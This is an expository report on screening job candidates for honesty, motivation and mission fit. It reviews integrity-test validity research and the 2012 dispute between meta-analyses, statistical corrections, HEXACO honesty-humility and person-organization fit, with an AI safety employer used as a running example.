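# Screening job candidates for integrity, motivation and mission alignment

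## What employers screen for and how a screening method is judged

Besides checking that candidates can do the work, many employers try to learn whether they are honest, why they want the job, and whether they share the organization's purpose. Psychologists have studied the usual screening methods for decades, mostly in ordinary workplaces where employers worried about theft or absence. Employers with a public mission ask the same questions. They include AI safety organizations, where a job can give access to research that the employer badly wants to keep secret.

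Suppose such an organization is about to hire an engineer who did very well on the programming exercises. In her interviews she said that advanced AI could do great harm, that she has turned down better-paid work, and that she would speak up if a release looked unsafe. The employer now knows a good deal about her skill, because she has just shown it, but her motives and integrity are harder to judge. The organization's mission is on its website, so a candidate who merely wants the job can give the same answers as one who believes in the mission. The employer can perhaps check whether she turned down better-paid work, but not what she will do in three years if a manager is angry with her or a rival offers her a job.

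Personnel psychologists distinguish maximum performance (what people can do when they try their hardest) from typical performance (what they do over a long stretch). In a 2023 article on what validity research means for employers, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues illustrate maximum performance with US Army studies from the 1980s, in which soldiers did tasks such as fixing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off the steps. Most people give their best for a short time when observed. A day of interviews is much like the radio exercise in this way, but honesty matters most when nobody is watching.

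### Honesty, motive and mission

Integrity is a person's lasting tendency to be honest and to keep rules and promises even when breaking them would benefit them. Motivation is a person's reason for wanting the job, which may be money, curiosity, status or a desire to benefit other people, which researchers call prosocial motivation. Mission alignment is agreement with an organization's purpose that is strong enough to guide a person's choices when that purpose conflicts with self-interest. A person can be eager to help others and still think the organization goes about it the wrong way.

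Trustworthiness is broader than any of these. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that person. They argue that trustworthiness depends on ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the party who trusts) and integrity, which can vary independently.

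A candidate can have integrity without mission alignment, or alignment without integrity. An accountant at the engineer's organization has no opinion about AI, but he keeps accurate books, respects confidences, and leaves when a bank offers him more. He is a safe hire with respect to most of what an employer fears. A colleague devoted to the mission finds a test result that would embarrass the organization, and she hides it because bad publicity would set the cause back. Her alignment is what motivates her to lie, yet an interviewer who listens for conviction will probably rate her above the accountant. Mayer and colleagues discuss a similar figure, a manager of doubtful integrity who favors one employee at other people's expense, and ask whether that employee can help wondering when her own turn will come. An organization that benefits from an employee's lies has the same reason to wonder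 whether she will eventually lie to it.

A researcher may also be sincere at his interview and change his mind two years later, or the organization may be what changed. He deceived nobody, and no test could have detected a belief he did not yet hold. His integrity shows in whether he argues his case and resigns, or stays on and quietly leaks documents.

This report uses a narrower definition of integrity than Mayer and colleagues, who hold that a person has integrity only if the trusting party finds that person's principles acceptable. By their definition, someone committed to profit at all costs lacks integrity, even if they act consistently on that principle. This is a reasonable way to describe how trust forms, but it makes integrity depend partly on agreement about values. For hiring, it seems better to assess integrity separately from agreement about values, because otherwise an honest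 dissenter looks like a person of low integrity.

The same person may be honest in one situation and dishonest in another. *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, a set of lecture slides by the psychologist Paul Sackett, includes a quiz about taking or keeping $20 from a friend's wallet in a locker room, a cash drawer, a cash machine, a sales clerk who gives too much change, or a wallet on the street. Many people who would never take money from the friend's wallet would keep the extra change. A hiring test can at best estimate a person's tendency to act honestly, and their behavior will also depend on the situations they meet on the job.

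### The tools

An integrity test is a questionnaire meant to predict dishonest or harmful conduct at work. Overt tests contain direct questions about theft and honesty, such as "do you think it is stealing to take small items home from work?", an example from a 1990 review by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress. Personality-based tests infer the same tendency from traits, using questions that seem unrelated to theft, such as "do you make your bed?" Interviewers ask candidates about past conduct or present beliefs, and some organizations add a culture interview, a non-technical conversation about values and motives that helps them decide whether the candidate suits the organization. Questionnaires on values or preferences measure person–organization fit, the match between a person's values or traits and those of the organization. One sample item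 in *Job-Fit Measures*, a guide from the US government's personnel office (OPM), measures how much the applicant prefers a workplace that "doesn't demand constant adaptation". Employers can also influence who applies through the pay they set and the wording of the advertisement. Background vetting means asking former employers about the candidate and searching records. American employers also used lie detectors until a 1988 federal ban stopped most private firms from doing so. According to OTA, the ban boosted the written tests.

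Any tool that relies on a candidate's own words is vulnerable to faking, which means deliberately giving untrue answers to look like a better candidate. OPM's *Integrity/Honesty Tests* warns that overt tests can make the right answer obvious.

### Validity and the studies behind it

Publishers and researchers defend a screening method by citing its validity, which in this field usually means the correlation between a score at hiring and a later outcome, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Researchers call the outcome the criterion, and a validity figure is hard to interpret unless the criterion is named. OTA declined to call integrity tests valid or invalid because some scientists call a test valid if it predicts an outcome somewhat better than a random procedure would, and most readers would take the word to mean much more.

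The most convincing way to obtain such a figure is a predictive study, in which an employer tests applicants, hires them, and later checks how they behaved. In one study that OTA examined, 169 applicants for hotel jobs took an integrity test, and the employer hired all of them regardless of their scores. It later terminated 37 of the 53 who had failed (70 percent) and 49 of the 116 who had passed (42 percent), a correlation of about .26. Few employers will hire people who have just failed an honesty test. If they hire only those who passed, the study covers a narrower range of scores than the applicants had, which usually lowers the correlation. This is called range restriction.

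A concurrent study is quicker. Researchers give the test to people who already work at the firm and compare their scores with what the firm knows about them. According to Sackett and colleagues, about 80 percent of the studies in meta-analyses (analyses that pool many studies) of hiring methods are of this kind. But current staff have less reason to fake their answers than applicants do, because they aren't trying to win a job. The worst thieves may also have left already. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a large meta-analysis published as a technical report, found that concurrent studies may overstate how well integrity tests predict counterproductive work behavior (deliberate conduct that harms the employer or colleagues, such as theft, sabotage or unjustified absence) among real applicants.

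### Three ways of finding out what people did

A study also needs someone to report the outcome, and the choice of source can change the result more than the choice of test. Supervisors are the usual source for job performance, but they see only part of what their staff do, and a competent thief hides the theft from them. They also disagree with one another. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) reports that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at .68 in nonmanagerial jobs, and Sackett and colleagues cite an average of only .46 for managers. Sackett and colleagues also complain that many published studies report "overall performance" without stating whether it includes honesty or helpfulness.

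Workers know what they did, so researchers often ask them, usually with a promise of anonymity or at least no penalty. But admitting a past wrong "is itself an act of honesty", as OTA put it, and a dishonest worker can deny everything on both the test and the misconduct survey. If people confess freely, an employer could ask them directly instead of using the test. A correlation between the two questionnaires may show mainly that people describe themselves consistently. Workers and supervisors do not agree closely even on ordinary performance. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, which pooled 115 samples and 37,752 people, found a correlation of .22 between their ratings.

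Personnel records of dismissals, absences and thefts look more objective, but they include only the thefts that somebody detected. OTA pointed out that if the thieves who do best on the test are also the best at avoiding detection, the recorded correlation could be higher or lower than the true one, with no way to tell which. Records also need interpreting. One study treated mishandled cash as theft, though some of the cashiers may only have been careless. Another inferred theft from how much money volunteer bell-ringers for the Salvation Army brought back, though some may have stood where people gave less. The hotel study's outcome was termination, which has many causes besides dishonesty.

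*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 104 studies and found that the tests' validity depended heavily on how counterproductive behavior was measured. Validity was .42 against workers' own reports, .11 against other people's reports and .15 against employee records. Part of the gap may come from misconduct that only the culprit knows about, and part from people describing themselves consistently on the test and in their reports. These figures alone can't separate the two explanations, but a vendor who quotes only the .42 is omitting the two lower estimates.

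### What a correlation is worth

Correlations are hard to picture. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) cite research in which people found plain probabilities easier to understand and more useful, and there is a simple conversion. Take a candidate who scores above the median on the test. If test scores and later performance follow a joint normal distribution (two bell curves, linked by a correlation r), the chance that this candidate will also be above the median at work is

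1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the derivation. When r is 0, a quarter of all candidates are above the median on both counts. As r rises, that quarter grows at a rate equal to the height of the joint distribution at its center, 1/(2π√(1−r²)), and summing this from 0 up to r gives 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π. Half of all candidates are above the median on the test, so dividing by one half yields the formula.

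Van Iddekinge and colleagues found an average correlation of .12 between integrity tests and job performance. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993), in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, had estimated .41 for supervisors' ratings of performance. Unlike the .12, that figure is adjusted upward for imperfect ratings and range restriction. For comparison, Sackett and colleagues estimated .31 for tests of cognitive ability, also after adjustment. The last column of the table uses another result in Meyer, which gives the spread of one variable when the other is known. The column applies it to a candidate who scores two standard deviations above the average (roughly the top 2 percent).

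| Validity | Source of the figure | Chance of above-median performance, given a test score above the median | The same chance, given a score two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relation | 50% | 50% |
| .12 | Integrity tests, Van Iddekinge and colleagues | 54% | 60% |
| .31 | Cognitive ability tests, Sackett and colleagues | 60% | 74% |
| .41 | Integrity tests, Ones and colleagues | 63% | 82% |

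At a correlation of .12, an employer who picks at random from the top half of the scores gets 54 above-median workers in every hundred, compared with 50 by chance. Even at .41, the most favorable of these figures for integrity tests, a test score is only about as informative about job performance as a father's height is about his son's. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, a teaching note on this way of expressing correlations, applies the formula to Karl Pearson's 1896 data on fathers and sons, whose heights correlated at .40, and finds that a man taller than average had a 63 percent chance of having a son taller than average.

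Each figure is also an average over many workplaces. Structured interviews, which put the same job-related questions to every candidate, average .42 in the estimates of Sackett and colleagues, but the middle 80 percent of settings range from .18 to .66, equivalent to 56 to 73 percent on the measure in the table's third column. The conversion to percentages suits outcomes that vary smoothly, as performance ratings roughly do, but not theft or betrayal, which most employees never commit. For those, the percentage depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people who will do it at all.

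The value of four extra good workers in a hundred depends on how many people the employer hires. As Sackett describes it, the case for integrity tests is that a workforce chosen with the test should misbehave less overall than one chosen without it. A supermarket chain can accept many individual mistakes if its workforce improves overall, but the organization with the engineer is making a single decision.

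### Outcomes that matter to a mission-driven employer

An employer wants to know whether candidates will stay, tell managers things they do not want to hear, refuse orders they ought to refuse, and keep secrets. Researchers have mostly measured other outcomes. The studies that Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled cover job performance, performance in training, counterproductive behavior and turnover. Only turnover matches an item on the employer's list, and the average correlation for it was .07. The match is rough, because turnover counts can combine people who left for money with people who left on principle.

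Research on integrity tests does cover breaches of confidentiality, but it groups them with other misconduct. *Integrity Tests*, a summary of the field from QIC-WD, an American center that studies the child-welfare workforce, lists revealing confidential information as a counterproductive act, alongside lateness, theft and arguing with customers. A test could predict the total of such acts quite well because it predicts lateness, even if it doesn't predict leaks. Analysts also told OTA that employers used the tests mainly for less-skilled jobs, such as convenience-store staff and retail clerks. Clerks have little confidential information to reveal.

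Some of the usual measures may count candor and principled refusal as faults. Some definitions of workplace deviance that OTA found include taking part in a strike. One true-false item on a personality-based test reads "you would never talk back to a boss or a teacher", and an engineer who objects to an unsafe release would lose points if "true" is scored as the better answer. Supervisors' ratings carry a similar risk. Mayer and colleagues mention the superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. That superior would presumably also give a candid employee a poor rating, and in a validity study the rating would count as evidence against any test that had correctly identified the employee as candid.

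## Validity studies of integrity tests and the dispute over early estimates

For decades, researchers have checked integrity tests against supervisors' ratings, personnel records and workers' own admissions of misconduct, though all three are flawed measures. Two large reviews have pooled the results. The correlation between test scores and job performance was more than twice as high in the first review as in the second, and nobody has established why.

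Much of the evidence comes from the firms that sell the tests. American companies have sold honesty questionnaires since at least 1951, the date of the Reid Report, but the polygraph was long more popular. According to an estimate repeated by FindLaw, a legal information site, employers gave about four million polygraph tests a year before the 1988 ban, 70 to 80 percent of them for hiring. Publishers hoping to replace the polygraph had a strong incentive to show that their questionnaires worked.

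### What the tests ask and what they measure

One overt item that QIC-WD quotes asks whether the candidate agrees that everybody steals a little and that he is no different. Another asks him to fill in the dollar value of the supplies he takes home each month beyond what his work requires. *Integrity Tests and the Five-Factor Model of Personality* (Marcus, Höft and Riediger, 2006) cites a question about whether the candidate has ever thought about stealing money at work without doing it. A personality-based test might instead ask whether he is more sensible than adventurous, or whether he works steadily at whatever he takes on.

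Test authors also built the two kinds differently. For the leading overt tests, they mostly wrote questions about attitudes to theft and rule-breaking. Several personality-based tests descend from questionnaires whose authors tried out many items on offenders and non-offenders and kept those the two groups answered differently, whether or not the items had anything else in common. According to Marcus and colleagues, none of the established tests is based on a definition of integrity, and the label "integrity" came into use long after the best-known tests did, replacing labels such as "honesty".

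Psychologists have mostly used the five-factor model to investigate what integrity tests measure. The model describes personality in terms of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) noted in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, the technical report behind their 1993 article, that publishers claimed to measure anything from moral reasoning to energy level. They suspected that all the tests measured conscientiousness, meaning dependability, care and responsibility. By 1994 they had gone further, arguing that the tests measure one very broad trait that combines conscientiousness with agreeableness and emotional stability. Their evidence was an almost perfect correlation between a combined score from many integrity tests and a combined score from many personality scales.

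Marcus and colleagues object that adding up questionnaires produces high correlations almost by itself. Suppose there are ten integrity tests and ten personality scales, and any two of the twenty correlate at a modest .30. The correlation between the two totals is then

.30 / (1/10 + 9/10 × .30) = .81

because the quirks of single questionnaires tend to cancel out in a sum while the little they share accumulates. With a hundred questionnaires on each side it would be .98. The totals can look like one and the same trait even if no single test has much in common with any single scale, and an employer normally buys a single test.

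Marcus and colleagues tested both accounts on the same data. For a personality-based test, one broad trait fitted poorly, while a mixture of narrow and partly unrelated traits fitted well. The mixture also fitted better for an overt test, but by much less. A low score on a personality-based test may therefore come from hostility, low energy or a casual attitude to rules, and only the last has much to do with keeping a promise when breaking it would benefit the candidate.

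### The 1993 estimate

Marcus and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the practical value of integrity tests no longer seemed a matter of debate, and the main reason they gave was *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. Its database contains 665 correlations based on 576,460 data points. Ones and colleagues contacted the publishers of all 43 tests that an earlier review had found in use in the United States, and some publishers sent computer printouts of results that nobody had written up. Only 247 of the correlations came from published studies or reviews. Another 122 came from sources that gave no correlation, so the researchers computed one from the figures supplied and adjusted it upward to correct for the information lost when a study sorts people into two groups, such as pass and fail. About three quarters of the 665 came from service industries, above all from shops.

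The estimate averaged .34 over the 222 correlations with job performance. Ones and colleagues put more trust in a small subset of this evidence, 23 predictive studies that used supervisors' ratings and covered 6,674 applicants in total. These studies produced the article's best-known estimate, .41. After allowing for chance and measurement error, the researchers found so little variation between studies that they expected this figure to hold in every workplace.

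That subset, however, seems to leave out the largest predictive study that used supervisors' ratings, which covered 6,884 people and found an uncorrected correlation of only .15. It can't be among the 23 studies or among those that followed existing employees, because each group has fewer than 6,884 people in total. Presumably its source didn't make clear whether the people were applicants, a common gap in these reports. According to *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, a 2022 review of hiring methods by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, the 23 studies averaged .25 before any correction. If the 6,884 people were applicants, including them would lower that average to about .20.

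The database contains little data on specialists. Only 11 of the correlations with performance, covering 754 people, came from jobs that Ones and colleagues classed as highly complex. The estimate for those jobs was .46, and Ones and colleagues warned that it might not be robust. QIC-WD nevertheless cites the 1993 article for the claim that the tests also work in complex jobs, including professional and senior management ones.

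The overall average for counterproductive behavior was .47, which is close to meaningless because single results varied far more than chance and measurement error could explain. Ones and colleagues sorted the studies by type of test, by design, by whether the people were applicants or employees, and by the source of the information about their conduct. When current employees took an overt test and also reported their own misconduct of all kinds, the corrected correlation was .99. They counted such results as evidence that the tests measure the right trait, but another possible reading is that the employees were more or less filling in the same questionnaire twice. The figure was .46 for applicants, who had a reason to hold back.

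The most relevant evidence for hiring comes from studies in which employers tested applicants and later learned about their conduct from someone other than the applicants. Overt tests predicted misconduct in general with a validity of .39, and personality-based tests with a validity of .29, the latter from 62 studies of 76,835 applicants. The .39 looks fragile, since the same kind of study with existing employees gave only .09, a difference that Ones and colleagues could not readily explain. Although overt tests ask many questions about stealing, they predicted detected theft less well than broader misconduct such as lateness and rule-breaking, with a validity of only .13. There were no such studies of theft for personality-based tests. Poor records of theft could partly explain the low figure, but Ones and colleagues calculated that even if the records had a reliability of only .30, it would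 rise no higher than .20.

### How corrections raise a figure

The studies behind the .41 estimate found an average correlation of .25, which two adjustments raised to .41. To illustrate the adjustments with invented numbers, suppose a test correlates at .20 with supervisors' ratings.

The first adjustment corrects for error in the supervisors' ratings. If two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at .60, researchers assume that 60 percent of the variation in ratings reflects how well people work and the rest reflects who rated them. On that assumption, a single supervisor's rating correlates with actual performance at .77, the square root of .60. Researchers therefore divide the test's correlation with ratings, .20, by .77 to estimate its correlation with actual performance, which comes to .26.

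The second adjustment deals with range restriction. Suppose the scores of the people in the study have a standard deviation only .70 times that of all applicants. Researchers turn this ratio upside down (U = 1/.70 = 1.43) and put it into a formula, in which r is the correlation so far:

R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

With r at .26, the result is .36. The original .20 has almost doubled, and nobody has collected any new data.

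Both steps are legitimate in principle, because an employer cares about people's actual work rather than one supervisor's opinion of it, and wants to know how well the test would sort applicants, who vary more than the people already hired. But each step depends on an estimate, often taken from other studies. The first raises a correlation by 29 percent if the reliability of ratings is .60, and by 39 percent if it is .52, another value researchers often use. The second can distort the result more, because the ratio of .70 may come from studies quite unlike the ones it is used to correct.

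### The second meta-analysis

Van Iddekinge and colleagues re-examined the validity of integrity tests in 2012 because some researchers doubted the rigor of the older studies and disliked the field's reliance on unpublished data from test publishers. They included only studies that met professional standards for test validation and described their design and analysis in enough detail to be judged. Publishers and other researchers each wrote about half of the remaining studies.

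Van Iddekinge and colleagues found an average validity of .12 for job performance, or .15 after correction for unreliable ratings. For counterproductive behavior the corresponding figures were .26 and .32, but workers' own reports raised that average. The figures were .11 for other people's reports and .15 for records, much lower than the older review's .39 and .29 for applicants, although Van Iddekinge and colleagues didn't restrict theirs to applicants.

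The cleanest comparison between the two meta-analyses uses job performance and only studies in which employers tested applicants and supervisors rated them later. Each meta-analysis includes about 7,000 people from such studies, and Sackett and colleagues report the results at every stage of correction.

| | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of this design | 23 | 24 |
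| Average correlation as observed | .25 | .11 |
| After correction for unreliable ratings | .35 | .15 |
| After correction for range restriction as well | .41 | .18 |

The gap is already there before any correction. Different choices about reliability or range restriction widen it somewhat, but they didn't create it.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that the average corrected validity for job performance was .27 in test publishers' studies and .12 in other studies. Publishers could produce this gap by running many studies and releasing only the best results, but also by running better studies or studying better tests. The older review, by Ones and colleagues, has no comparable figure. It found practically no difference between the correlations in published and unpublished studies, but this doesn't show whether publishers report higher validities, because a publisher's study can appear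 in a journal and an independent study can go unpublished.

### The exchange of 2012

The *Journal of Applied Psychology* published the new meta-analysis with two critiques, a reply, and an attempt at arbitration. The first critique, *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012), was openly written from the position of an interested party. Three of its six authors had already joined the dispute in *Integrity Testing* (Jones, Arnold and Harris, 1991), which complained that the OTA report might mislead businesses and state legislatures. A fourth, Michael Cunningham, later co-wrote the QIC-WD summary, which calls the tests strong predictors of performance and counterproductive behavior and cites the 2012 meta-analysis only on turnover. These connections don't make their objections wrong, but readers who learn about the tests from such summaries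 may never learn of the lower estimates.

Harris and colleagues questioned how Van Iddekinge and colleagues had coded the statistics of past studies and corrected for unreliable outcome measures, and they resented the implication that publishers produce biased research. They also pointed out that employers usually combine an integrity test with other methods, so the validity a client gets differs from that of the test alone. Their broadest complaint was that the new meta-analysis left out several kinds of study, including laboratory experiments, comparisons between groups already known to differ in honesty, and studies of whole shops or companies whose losses fell after they began testing.

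The older review gives little support to this last point. Ones and colleagues wrote in 1992 that comparisons of criminals with other people, and falls in a company's losses after it introduces a test, do not by themselves show that the test can pick out the right applicants. A chain that starts testing because of theft may well install cameras and count its stock more often in the same year, which could also reduce losses. A questionnaire that can tell convicts from shop assistants may still fail to identify which shop assistants are likely to steal.

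In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012) argued that the new database was only part of the available evidence, that many of its scales were not integrity tests, and that the range-restriction corrections were deficient. They also criticized Van Iddekinge and colleagues for not sorting the studies by several characteristics at once, as the 1993 analysis had done, and said that bias was not the most likely explanation for the difference between publishers' studies and others. The charge about scales is the most serious. If many of the questionnaires were never meant to predict dishonesty, their weak results would lower the average without showing an employer how well the tests on sale work.

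In their reply, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) stood by their results and argued that the disputed decisions had little or no effect on them. They also re-examined the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis, and only about 30 percent met their inclusion criteria. Some types of excluded study produced suspiciously high validities, up to .80 after correction for studies that compared test scores with polygraph results. A polygraph is another way of trying to detect dishonesty, with well-known errors of its own, and doesn't measure conduct at work, so a high correlation with its results is little evidence of how a new employee will behave.

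Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, looked for the source of the disagreement. They focused on studies that followed applicants and didn't rely on self-reports. The gap between the estimates did not seem to come from the rules for excluding studies, the statistical corrections, or chance differences in which studies reached each database. They could not check further because neither team had published a full list of the correlations it used.

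This is hard to reconcile with the 30 percent. If most of the older studies fail the stricter rules, the rules are the likely reason the two meta-analyses differ, and showing otherwise would require the missing lists. Sackett and colleagues still regard both meta-analyses as good work whose results differ for unknown reasons. They also mention that the unpublished publishers' studies, which Ones and colleagues worked hard to collect, are not available to anyone trying to reconcile the two. An employer who has to plan on one of the figures has some reason to prefer the lower, since it rests on studies that had to document their methods and so could be inspected, though the older studies may also have been sound.

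### Where the figure of .31 comes from

Recent summaries of hiring research list the validity of integrity tests for job performance as .31. The number comes from the 2022 review by Sackett and colleagues, but it isn't a result of the argument that made the review famous.

The argument concerns range restriction. Researchers need the scores of all applicants to measure how much narrower the range is among those hired, and normally only predictive studies have those scores. Restriction in these studies can be severe. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation among those hired falls to .60 of the original, which gives a U of 1.67. In a concurrent study, the employees were hired by some other method, perhaps an interview. Even if that method correlated with the new test at .50 and the employer took only the top 30 percent, the standard deviation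 would still be about .90 of the original. The right correction would then be around 10 percent, and it is usually less.

Researchers had been taking large correction factors from the few predictive studies that reported them and applying them to every study in a meta-analysis. In a European meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests, for example, an observed validity of .29 rose to .40 after correction for unreliable ratings and then to .62 after correction for range restriction, although 78 percent of the studies had tested current employees. Sackett and colleagues would make only the first correction, which leaves the estimate at .40. They admit that they had used and taught the faulty method. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recall in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that one of the journal's reviewers asked why they hadn't published the point forty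 years earlier. The revision also changed the estimates for interviews.

For integrity tests, the fault affects only the broader estimate of .34. Ones and colleagues derived a modest range-restriction correction (U = 1.23) from 79 cases and applied it throughout, though 76 percent of the studies were concurrent. Without the correction, the estimate is .29. Correcting only the predictive studies would give about .30, if their results were similar to those of the others. The .41 estimate is unaffected because all 23 studies behind it were predictive. Sackett and colleagues raise it to .44 because the formula used in 1993 assumes that employers chose people on the integrity test alone, which they rarely do. A formula for selection on other grounds gives a larger correction.

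The .31 is the average of this .44 and the .18 from Van Iddekinge and colleagues, weighted by sample size, which was about the same in both. The fall from .41 to .31 comes entirely from the newer data.

The .31 estimate is the average of two good reviews' results, .18 and .44. Averaging is sensible when good reviews disagree, but neither review found .31, and at least one of them must be wrong. By the conversion used earlier, a candidate who scores above the median has about a 56 percent chance of above-median performance if validity is .18, 60 percent if it is .31, and nearly 65 percent if it is .44. The 2023 article by Sackett and colleagues also estimates how much validity varies between settings. The standard deviation is .20, among the largest in their table, and one workplace in ten can expect a validity below .05. Part of that spread comes from the disagreement between the two reviews.

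Some researchers have disputed the case against correcting concurrent studies for range restriction. Oh, Le and Roth took Sackett and colleagues to be advising against such corrections in general, and described settings in which range restriction would be substantial. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, a commentary on the 2023 article, disputes the assumption about how closely the test under study correlates with whatever the employer used to hire people. If managers had hired people based on accurate impressions of who was dependable, scores on a dependability test given to those staff later would be more restricted than Sackett and colleagues assume. Ones and colleagues noted in 1992 that dismissing dishonest workers can restrict the range further.

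The reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, supports corrections wherever the necessary information exists. It argues that meta-analyses usually lack this information, because the original studies rarely describe how the employees were hired, and that in most situations omitting the correction makes the estimate only a little too low. That seems right as a rule for combining old studies, though an employer that knows how it hired its own staff can do better by applying the correction. The dispute matters very little for the .31 estimate, because both of its components come from studies of applicants.

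The revision covers only job performance. Nobody has worked out a similar compromise for counterproductive behavior, which most employers buy integrity tests to prevent.

### Honesty-humility

To predict dishonesty, psychologists can also measure it as an ordinary personality trait, without a commercial integrity test. The HEXACO model describes personality with six traits, one more than the five-factor model. The additional trait, honesty-humility, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (2019) compared the two models and found that honesty-humility was the trait most strongly related to deviance (roughly, counterproductive behavior). Conscientiousness came second and agreeableness third, while extraversion and openness contributed little. This ranking fits the older finding that integrity tests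 are related to conscientiousness and agreeableness, and it suggests that the five-factor model lacks the trait that matters most for predicting deviance.

The narrower components of honesty-humility do not predict deviance equally well. In *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO* (2020), fairness alone explained almost as much of the variation in deviance as all six HEXACO traits together, although the overall honesty-humility score partly obscured this. Fairness here means an unwillingness to cheat or steal for gain. It is the part of the model most like an overt integrity test, and an employer who measured only fairness would be asking much the same questions as those in the Reid Report. According to Stehlík's *Big Five vs. HEXACO* (2025), a more recent meta-analysis by Pletzer and Abrahams extends the comparison of the two models to task performance.

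Where workers report their own deviance, these results have the same weakness as integrity-test studies that rely on confessions. *Moral Character in the Workplace* offers somewhat better evidence because it found that people's descriptions of their own moral character predicted consequential behavior over the following months. It argues against psychologists who attribute behavior mostly to the situation and very little to personality. The respondents were answering a survey, however, not applying for a job.

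## Validity studies of interviews and values-fit ratings

A supermarket and an AI laboratory could use the same integrity test, since both want honest staff. But mission alignment depends on the employer as well as the candidate, so psychologists who study person–organization fit have to describe both and compare them. Many employers skip this step and let an interviewer judge fit. Researchers have studied fit questionnaires and interviews at length, but have rarely studied interviews that assess fit, such as culture interviews.

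### Three ways of measuring fit

The most laborious way to measure values fit is to have the candidate describe her own values and have other people, usually the current staff, describe the organization's. Researchers call the match between the two descriptions objective fit. Subjective fit is the match between one person's descriptions of herself and the organization. To measure perceived fit, researchers ask how well the person fits. QIC-WD's *Employee Fit* (2022) quotes a common item: "My personal values match my organization's values and culture."

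These measures can give different results. Suppose the engineer values caution and believes her prospective employer does too, but its staff would say speed comes first. Her subjective and perceived fit are high, but her objective fit is low, and she may find this out only after she has joined. Kristof-Brown, Schneider and Su (2023) conclude in *Person-organization fit theory and research* that every way of measuring fit has strengths and weaknesses. An applicant can fake any of them, but to fake objective fit she has to guess how the staff would answer.

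Researchers often calculate objective fit by having both sides rank the same values and then correlating the rankings. Here is an invented example with six values.

| Value | Organization, as its staff rank it | Engineer | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Candor | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Teamwork | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Invention | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Speed | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Prestige | 6 | 6 | 3 |

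The correlation between two rankings of n values is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between the two ranks of a value. For the engineer, the squared differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and the correlation is 1 − 72/210 = .66. For the second candidate they add up to 20, which gives .43.

The engineer therefore fits better, although she ranks the organization's first value fourth. The second candidate agrees with the staff about the top two values and disagrees about the rest. The formula gives a disagreement about first place no more weight than one about last place, so an employer that cares about one value above all would do better to ask about that value. Rankings also leave out how strongly people hold their values. The main alternative is to have both sides rate each value and subtract one rating from the other. In the meta-analysis described next, however, these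 difference scores predicted job performance even less well than correlations did (.05 against .13).

### What fit predicts

Arthur, Bell and colleagues (2006), in *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making*, pooled 46 sources to test whether fit predicts outcomes well enough to be used in hiring. They estimated a validity of .15 for job performance (36 samples, 5,377 people), .24 for turnover (8 samples, 2,476 people) and .31 for work attitudes such as job satisfaction and commitment to the organization (109 samples, 108,328 people). The positive figure for turnover means that people who fit are less likely to leave.

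All three figures include an upward adjustment for unreliable measurement of fit. Employers don't benefit from that adjustment, because they have to hire on imperfect fit scores. The practical value of fit therefore lies between these figures and the unadjusted correlations of .12, .21 and .25.

Validity also varies a good deal around these averages. Arthur and colleagues calculated credibility intervals, which show how much true validity probably varies between settings. In 95 percent of settings, validity should be above −.09 for job performance and above −.06 for turnover. Both intervals include zero, so an employer can't assume that fit predicts either outcome in its own workplace. If validities follow a bell curve, people who fit better perform no better than their colleagues, or worse, in about one workplace in six. The interval for attitudes stays above zero.

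The results depend on how researchers measured fit and when.

| | Job performance | Turnover | Work attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | .15 | .24 | .31 |
| Objective fit | .12 | .23 | .26 |
| Subjective fit | .16 | one study only | .45 |
| Perceived fit | .21 | .32 | .62 |
| Fit measured before the outcome | .12 | .24 | .41 |
| Fit and outcome measured on the same day | .14 | no studies | .30 |

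Perceived fit has the strongest correlations in every column, especially for attitudes. But employees report their own attitudes and usually rate their own fit too, so someone in a good mood about her job will probably say both that she is satisfied and that she fits. The same weakness inflates the validity of integrity tests when they are compared with workers' own confessions. *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005), a meta-analysis of 172 studies, sorted some of the evidence by who supplied the ratings. The correlation between fit and helpful conduct beyond the job's formal duties was .45 when the same person rated both and .06 when different people did, although only three studies were of the second kind. The meta-analysis found no such pattern for overall performance.

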